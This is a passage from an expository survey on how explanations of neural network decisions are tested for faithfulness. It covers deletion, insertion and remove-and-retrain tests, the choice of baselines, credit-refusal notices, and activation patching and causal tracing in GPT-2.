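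Highlighting the entire review would get the best result on both measures, so a fair comparison has to control for length. For attributions, which score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. On film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 when the ranking was random. The drop was 0.129 for attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when the network combines them. Attention weights agreed more closely than LIME's ranking with the words that people had marked, so they were more plausible but less faithful by this measure.

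Researchers still use both measures on large language models, with some changes. Sun computes them from the logarithms of probabilities, so that a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. This suits language models, which may give only a small probability to any particular answer. Sun deletes one to five tokens (words or parts of words) from short inputs and 1% to 5% of the tokens from long ones.

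When the output is a passage of text, a deletion test can't simply measure the drop in one class's probability. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write again from only the selected source sentences, or from everything else, and uses a second model to judge whether the new text supports the original sentence. Deleting the selected sentences had a limited effect, because a language model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. As with "great" and "superb", the information is available from a second source, but here that source is the model itself, so deleting input cannot remove it.

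Attribution methods also differ in how widely they spread their scores, so deleting input in proportion to the scores removes more information for some methods than for others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this. Even with the correction, some methods do better on sufficiency because they find a compact set of evidence, and others on comprehensiveness because they find evidence spread across the text.

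### Deletion curves, insertion curves and infidelity

For images, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed removing pixels gradually, starting with those that the heatmap ranks highest, and plotting the probability of the predicted class as they go. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under each curve. For an image x with N pixels, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write these areas as averages over k from 1 to N:

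deletion area = (1/N) × Σ s(x with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion area = (1/N) × Σ s(blank image with the top k pixels of x restored)

A good heatmap has a small deletion area, because the probability falls quickly, and a large insertion area, because it rises quickly. The same calculation works for words. If the review is "great film, superb cast" and an attribution ranks "great" first and "superb" second, deleting the words in that order gives scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.3. If it ranks "film" second and "superb" third, the average is 0.5, which correctly counts as worse. The insertion area is 0.9 in both cases, because restoring "great" alone brings the score to its maximum.

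The two curves also tend to favour different heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favours sharp heatmaps, which pick out the few regions whose removal lowers the model's score most, while insertion favours more diffuse ones, which also include helpful context.

Deletion and insertion tests both remain common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve and uses the result as its faithfulness score. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce heatmaps that do well on both curves. During training, they rank regions and vary the grid that defines them, partly to stop the network from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts. If a method optimises a measure directly, a high score mainly shows that the optimisation worked. It is evidence of a truer heatmap only to the extent that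 the measure is a good one.

An attribution can also make a claim about amounts. If it gives "great" a score of 0.4, a reader may expect the output to fall by 0.4 when the word is deleted. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far such predictions are from the truth. If φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses, then:

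infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ·I is the predicted change in the output, s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual change, and lower infidelity is better. In the review, each word has the value 1 if present and 0 if deleted. One attribution gives 0.4 to both "great" and "superb", and a second gives 0 to both. If the test deletes one of the two words at a time, the output never changes, so the first attribution has an infidelity of 0.16 and the second has 0. If the test deletes both together, the output falls by 0.8, so the first has an infidelity of 0 and the second has 0.64.

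Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the changes to the input are tiny and affect single features, the best attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each feature. If they remove whole features one at a time, the best is occlusion, which scores each feature by the effect of removing it alone. If they remove random groups of features with particular weights, the best is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which features can be added, as the Wells Fargo loan method does. A researcher's choice of the distribution of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

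### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has had no examples with a tenth of the pixels painted grey. If its score falls, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar patches. The patches can also bias the classifier toward a particular class. Petsiuk and colleagues note that it may classify an oval region restored onto a plain background as a balloon.

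Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this is. They used a network that classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so lost information cannot explain most of the original network's drop in accuracy.

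The remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image. The experimenters replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour, starting with the top-ranked ones. They then train five new networks on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better method. The gradient and two other popular methods did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector that doesn't use the network, though all three had appeared to work without retraining. Two variants that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better than random.

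Retraining makes inputs with deletions familiar to the model, but it can also change which features the model uses. Suppose a classifier uses only the word "great", although "superb" appears in exactly the same reviews. An explanation that highlights "great" is correct. But if the experimenter deletes "great" everywhere and retrains, the new classifier will learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the explanation was about, and that redundant features can keep accuracy from dropping. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which features matter to the particular model.

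Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR with an artificial example that illustrates the same shift. Their data has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and they test a ranking that wrongly puts the other 12 first. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly ruins a linear model's accuracy, so the ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy holds until the informative features start to be deleted. Hooker and colleagues take this to show that retraining gives the correct result. However, all 16 features also contain a shared source of noise, and a least-squares model gives weight to the 12 in order to subtract that noise from the other four. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model relies on the 12, while ROAR correctly showed which features carry information about the label.

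Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that blurring a finished heatmap usually improves its ROAR score, even though blurring adds no information about the model. Blurred heatmaps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant with a different removal procedure. Scores improve because blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and neighbouring pixels make up for a missing clump less well than for scattered missing pixels. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained networks were still 71% accurate. When they removed half as a single random rectangle, which can cover the bird, accuracy was 28%.

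They also construct a case in which ROAR gives a better score to an explanation that contains no information about the model than to a faithful one. Each input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the first flip. Some models rely on the first flip and some on the second, and a faithful explanation selects the flip the model uses. When that is the second flip, removing it leaves the label in the input. An explanation that always selects the first flip, regardless of the model, scores better because removing that flip always removes the label.

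ROAR is still widely used, but it takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets and train five networks on each. Another reply to the objection, which needs less computation, is to change the pixels only slightly. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adds a faint copy of the heatmap to the image and measures how much accuracy falls. The model stays the same and the image remains close to the original. But the gradient gives the direction in which small changes move the output fastest, so the test favours it almost by design, and it was the best method in the paper's experiments.

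### The value that replaces a deleted feature

Researchers can remove a word from a text outright, but they have to replace a deleted pixel or a loan applicant's deleted income with another value, called a baseline. Even for a very simple model, the choice of baseline can change which explanation scores best. Suppose a model's score is 2a + b, and the input has a = 1 and b = 3. If the baseline is zero, deleting a lowers the score by 2 and deleting b lowers it by 3, so a good explanation should rank b first. If the baseline is an average input with a = 0 and b = 2, deleting a still lowers the score by 2, but deleting b lowers it by only 1, so a good explanation should rank a first.

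*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that for a linear model and a baseline of zero, the best ranking orders features by their value multiplied by their gradient. Any method that ranks the features differently scores worse, so choosing a baseline of zero determines in advance that this method will win.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each curve. For insertion, they restored pixels to a blurred image. Blurring avoids sharp edges like those of the balloon, and it raised every method's insertion scores. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they concern how well the test works on photographs and don't establish which baseline truly means "absent". *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* responds by reporting results with two kinds of replacement.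 Akter et al. treat the scores as complementary evidence about what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure of an explanation's quality.

### Scores that follow the model's confidence

Researchers sometimes use the same curves to judge which of several models is easiest to explain. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary image classifiers with robust ones, which had been trained on images altered to fool them. The robust classifiers scored better on deletion with every group of attribution methods, and the ordinary ones scored better on insertion.

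Most of this pattern arises because robust classifiers are less confident, and it has little to do with the heatmaps. One standard network gave its prediction an average probability of 0.89 after ordinary training and 0.56 after robust training. A deletion curve that starts at 0.56 has less area under it than one that starts at 0.89, even if both fall by the same proportion at every step. An insertion curve that ends at 0.56 also has less area under it, but in the insertion test a small area counts as a bad result. Across ten networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion area was 0.88, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. Across individual images, the correlation was 0.78.

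Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either curve to compare models that differ in confidence. The problem is less serious when researchers compare several methods on the same model and image, because every deletion curve then starts at the same height. Nourelahi and colleagues think a heatmap's effect on human performance would be one of the most objective measures, but they could not feasibly run a human experiment for every combination of network and method.

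### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues prove that better technique can't always bring the measures into agreement. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent, that scores 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They compare three attributions. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treat the two highest-scoring features of each attribution as the highlighted ones.

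| Attribution scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution matches the four individual drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 score only 1 by themselves, which gives it the worst sufficiency of the three. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 and 2 and so cuts the score to 1, which gives the third attribution the best comprehensiveness. Neither a strange model nor measurement error explains the disagreement, since adding a feature never lowers the model's score and every number in the table is exact. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. The experiments with insertion and deletion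 suggest that reversals are common for those two measures, at least when researchers pool results from models that differ in confidence.

Shanklin and colleagues locate the disagreement in three choices behind any such measure: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rebuild eight published measures in these terms, including these five:

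| Measure | Altered inputs | Response that favours the explanation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Highlighted features removed | Large fall in the score | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only highlighted features kept | Score stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion curve | Top-ranked features restored in steps | High score | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
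| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Larger changes for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |

They argue that the measures all test whether the explanation's claim matches the model's scores on different inputs. The measures test different claims, and the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which claim to test. If this is right, no experiment could show that comprehensiveness is correct and sufficiency mistaken. Their framework leaves out ROAR, which changes the model. It also allows a stricter idea of faithfulness, which requires the model's internal computation to run through whatever the explanation describes. Testing that requires intervening on internal activations.

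### The credit-refusal notice

Shanklin and colleagues propose settling the open choices according to how the explanation will be used, and they test the idea on US credit-refusal notices. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still state the principal reasons for refusing credit.

Shanklin and colleagues show that naming the factors with the largest shares, as the Wells Fargo method does, is equivalent to maximising a faithfulness score. To compute the score, one picks random groups of factors and replaces the applicant's values in each group with those of the approved reference profile. The score is the correlation, across groups, between the fall in risk and the fraction of the notice's reasons that the group contains. This equivalence makes clear that the choice of reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together both need justifying.

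A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the natural reference is someone who only just qualified. One of the two methods in the official guidance uses this comparison, which also shows applicants how far they fell short of the actual standard. The published illustration of the Wells Fargo method uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor, although the method would allow a borderline one.

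The setting does not resolve how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 when they occur together, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

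Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone, as this suggests, fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any weight, as with "great" and "superb" above. The official guidance forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, but it gives no method for ranking factors whose effects are joint.

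### Whether the use can settle the measure

Knowing how an explanation will be used rules out some measures. An applicant who can realistically fix one thing needs to know what fixing it would achieve, and a faithfulness score that averages over thousands of hypothetical combinations doesn't test that. But one use can have several purposes, and Congress also wanted notices to discourage discrimination. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a protected characteristic or a postcode that usually goes with it. For an applicant with both, changing one makes no difference, so a measure suited to finding a single fix would show no effect from the protected characteristic. An auditor would need a sufficiency test, which would show that the characteristic is enough for a refusal by itself. The same notice would therefore have to pass at least two tests, and the law doesn't specify which takes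 priority when there is room for only a few reasons.

Unfamiliar inputs remain a problem even after the claim is settled. Replacing an applicant's details with those of a borderline applicant is more realistic than replacing pixels with grey, because every value comes from a plausible person. But mixing two people's details can still produce a combination that no real applicant has, such as a two-year credit history with a ten-year-old loan, and the model's score for it may mean very little. Whether that matters is an empirical question that depends on the model and its training data, not on the purpose of the notice.

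Much of the research on attribution methods compares them on standard datasets with no particular user in mind, so no intended use can guide the choice of measure. Researchers can then report several measures and state the baseline, the order of removal and the claim that each measure tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which notes that insertion and deletion curves both depend on the baseline, offers a checklist for such reporting. Researchers should also choose their measures before seeing the results, whether or not there is a particular user. Otherwise, a developer whose explanation fails on comprehensiveness can report an accurate sufficiency score instead.

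## Activation patching of single components

Activation patching tests claims about which parts of a model produce an answer, such as the claims made by circuit explanations. The researcher keeps the input the same, replaces one internal activation with the value it had on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. A deletion test can show that a model depends on a word, but it can't show which parts of the model turn that word into an answer, because changing the input changes almost everything the model computes afterwards.

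Researchers studied activations for some years before they routinely intervened on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes work that flourished between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as sentence length from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by intervening on the activations.

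### The transformer and the running example

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and represent each token as a vector that passes through a series of layers. Each component of a layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's, while a feedforward network, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

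Much of the research on patching uses GPT-2 small and a task analysed in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is to predict the next word of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

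According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the name that occurs only once. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence. Testing the full circuit of 26 heads takes further methods, but patching can test the heads one at a time.

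### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know what one S-Inhibition Head contributes. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original sentence and saves the head's output. In the corrupted run, the model gets a version in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The patched run uses the corrupted version again, but the researcher replaces the head's output with the saved one, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If the model's output shifts back towards "Mary", the head carries information about the difference between the sentences.

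The usual measure is the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The values for different heads need not add up to 1, and a single value can be negative or greater than 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses the same formula with the logit of the correct answer alone. It calls the result "faithfulness", although the formula measures the effect of a patch, not the accuracy of an explanation.

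In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a head tends to shift the logit difference by a fairly constant amount, but the same shift can change the probability by very different amounts. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 would raise the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 would add less than two percentage points.

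The logit difference can also make a patch that merely damages the model look like a partial success. If the patch in the example made the two names equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and recovery would be 0.33, even though the patch had restored no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking each answer's logit.

The choice of corrupted sentence determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences in the example call for a name, so patching between them cannot identify the components that predict a name rather than some other word. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre helps to locate the components that deal with the landmark, and using an Italian translation instead locates those that represent the language.

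An older technique, ablation, replaces an activation with zero or with its average, which removes all these kinds of information at once. Zeros also tend to take the model further from its normal operation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers during training, warns of this problem, which resembles the one with grey pixels in deletion tests. Patching reduces the problem because each replacement value comes from a real run, but the patched value and the activations around it may still form a combination that no input would produce.

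### Causal mediation and causal tracing

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may affect the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a component of a language model as one such route between the model's input and its output.

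One study tested a language model for gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%. The total effect of the change is the rise in the ratio of "he" to "she", from 0.14 to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

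A researcher can run a model on the same sentence with and without a patch, and so measure the patch's effect on that sentence directly. A drug trial has to estimate the drug's effect by comparing patients, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without the drug. In a related experiment on attention in GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

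Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of activation patching called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should answer "Seattle". For the corrupted run, the researchers added random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens of "Space Needle". They then restored one internal state at a time to its value from the run without noise.

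Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention recovered 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

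Corrupting a sentence with random noise is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer, so patching has nothing to restore. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the choice of corruption and of measure can change the interpretation of the results, and recommends swapping tokens for similar ones instead of adding noise.

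### Restoring and disrupting an activation

The examples so far insert a clean activation into a corrupted run, to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run, to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. This is the same distinction as the one between sufficiency and comprehensiveness in deletion tests, and again neither result implies the other.

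Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Restore A alone | Disrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Behaviour stops |
| Either is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

A researcher who only restored activations would miss both components in the first case, and one who only disrupted them would miss both in the second.

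Restoring a component can also bring back the behaviour when other components did most of the computation. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer predicts "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted input consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back the prediction, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace". The neuron therefore has a recovery of 1 and the head 0, although the model needs both. A high recovery shows that the relevant information passes through a component, but not that the component computed it.

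Redundancy can almost completely hide a component's causal role. Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the end, did so instead. Wang and colleagues selected the eight strongest and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspect that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that can work without them.

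*Interpretability in the Wild* identified the original Name Mover heads by path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. The patch changed only what a head sent directly to the logits, so the other heads kept their original outputs and could not compensate. Ordinary patching lets later heads respond, so a small effect may mean either that a component does little or that other components have compensated for its loss. Backup heads often compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling a head that added 2 to the logit difference would lower that difference by only about 0.6.

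### Patching one direction within a component

A component's activation may contain thousands of numbers, and researchers often want to know which aspect of it matters. Many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, so a researcher can patch along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. For a direction v of length 1:

patched activation = original + (p − q) × v

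Here p is how far the activation from the other run extends along v, and q is how far the original one does.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed without finding anything the model normally uses. They built a tiny network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units. The units take the values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

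Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in an activation from an input of 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the first input and (5, 0, 5) for the second. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. In this second patch, the difference in the first unit moves the second unit away from 0, its constant value in normal operation. A researcher who checked only the output would judge the two patches equally successful.

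Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction to have a desired effect on the output, to look for a signal about which name comes first. They patched between sentences that differ in the order of the names, aiming to make the model choose the wrong one:

| What they patched in layer 8 | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
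|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation failed to push the model towards the wrong name, but patching one direction within it had a considerable effect. Removing the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero eliminated much of the effect. These weights compress 3,072 numbers into 768, so they map at least three-quarters of the dimensions to zero, which gives a search many dimensions in which to find such directions. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream lies where the S-Inhibition Heads should have written their signal and the Name Movers should read it, and further experiments supported it. Makelov and colleagues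 conclude that a successful patch needs other evidence to show that the model uses the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that the test for illusions would reject even the third unit of the tiny network, which both sides accept as genuine. They removed the part of that direction that the output weights ignore and calculated that the patch then changes the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. However, they left the shortened direction at a length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and the patch gives 5 once the direction is rescaled. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output responds to only one direction. So the tiny network can't show whether the test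 separates genuine directions from misleading ones.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. They argue that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since the model gets over 90% of them right. They also point out that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually contribute to one signal. If patching each of three components removed half of the logit difference, patching all three together would reverse the answer, even though patching any one alone would not.

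Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next component, and in their view a patch that exploits this variation reveals something about how the network represents information. The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is meant to show. The patch is direct evidence that changing this direction can change the output. But the failure of the whole-MLP patch is evidence against the model using the direction on ordinary sentences, because that patch inserts only activations that the MLP really produces. The whole-MLP patch could also fail because the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, since the same pattern should then appear in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

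### Editing a fact where tracing locates it

Changing a model's weights at a traced location seems a natural way to confirm the location. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes a small change to one middle-layer MLP so that, for instance, "Space Needle" retrieves "Paris". On 10,000 test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary retraining of one layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's high score is weak evidence that the location is right. ROME did better than retraining on harder tests, where its edits carried over to rewordings without disturbing unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues took their results as confirming that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

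*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits work best at the traced location, and whether they work better where tracing finds a stronger effect. Both questions require comparing edits at different locations, because a successful edit at the traced location alone answers neither. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary, the paper found that rank-one edits work whether or not the fact is present in the weights being edited.

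Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation, showing that patching one direction of an MLP's activation is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of its weights. An edit could therefore open a route that the model doesn't normally use, as the misleading patch does in the tiny network. Wu and colleagues object that, in the experiment on facts, Makelov's team trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may force one particular answer without revealing anything about how the model recalls facts.

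*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examined ROME edits such as making Rome the capital of Canada. The edits reliably changed the targeted sentence, but carried over much less reliably to the reversed statement and to synonyms. The paper concludes that ROME edits an association between particular words rather than a fact. It also reports that many individual traces do not show the pattern that Meng and colleagues found on average.

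Causal tracing is used to find the states that carry the information when a model recalls a fact, while editing experiments show where a change can make the model give a different answer. These places can differ, so a successful edit elsewhere doesn't prove that the tracing result is wrong. Researchers who want to correct a model should therefore choose the layer by comparing edits, but a successful edit isn't enough evidence to explain how the model works.

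### Whether an effect carries over

A circuit explanation combines many measurements of single components, usually on the assumption that a head's effect stays the same when another head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A makes B recompute, while patching B leaves A at its clean value, so neither experiment combines a changed A with an independently chosen value of B.

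Patching single components can hide interactions between them. For example, suppose the outputs of two heads, A and B, are each summarised as one number, both are 0 in the clean run, and B recomputes to twice the value of A. One possible mechanism produces a logit difference of A + B. Another produces A + B + A × (B − 2A), so the effect of B depends on A.

| Intervention | A | B | Output of the additive mechanism | Output of the rival |
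|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Patch A and B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Patching one head at a time gives identical results for the two mechanisms because the extra term is 0 whenever A is 0 or B is 2A. But after A has changed to 1, changing B from 0 to 5 adds 5 to the additive mechanism's output and 10 to the other mechanism's.

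Kadu and colleagues prove how much single patches can miss in idealised cases. If the mechanism is a polynomial of degree three in the outputs of two heads, it has 10 coefficients. When the connection between the heads is linear, single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of these coefficients, which leaves 30% of the possibilities untested. With five heads, they determine 16 out of 56, which leaves 71.4% untested. Single patches can miss only terms of degree five or higher when the connection rescales activations to a standard size, and they miss no polynomial terms when it is a softmax, the function that attention heads use to turn scores into weights.

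Real connections are not exactly linear, so Kadu and colleagues next examined 185 runs that recorded the outputs of two attention layers under patching, in GPT-2 small and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Every cubic interaction had some effect on single patches, because the recomputed values scatter around the line instead of lying on it. But in 171 of the 185 runs, the effect of the interaction that the connection makes hard to detect was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both sites than when they patched one. In 180 runs, this advantage of patching both sites was larger than it was for 95% of random alternatives.

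These figures measure how visible the interaction would be if the model had it, so they are not evidence that it exists. Kadu and colleagues also chose the analysis after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts and tasks, so the figure of 171 out of 185 applies to these runs, not to transformers in general.

To find out whether an interaction exists, they ran the two missing interventions from the table on the circuit for indirect objects. A was an S-Inhibition Head and B a Name Mover Head. They compared the effect of changing the Name Mover's output when the S-Inhibition Head was clean with the effect of the same change when it was not:

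contrast = (A and B changed) − (A changed, B held clean) − (B changed) + (neither changed)

If the Name Mover's effect carries over exactly, the contrast is 0. In the table, it is 0 for the additive mechanism and 5 for the rival. Kadu and colleagues measured it for 12 pairs of heads on three prompts, with 256 combinations of values in each run, and kept the 31 runs in which the output varied enough to be informative. In the median run, the contrast was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. These figures are root mean squares, a kind of average, and individual contrasts can be much larger. The largest contrast within a run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

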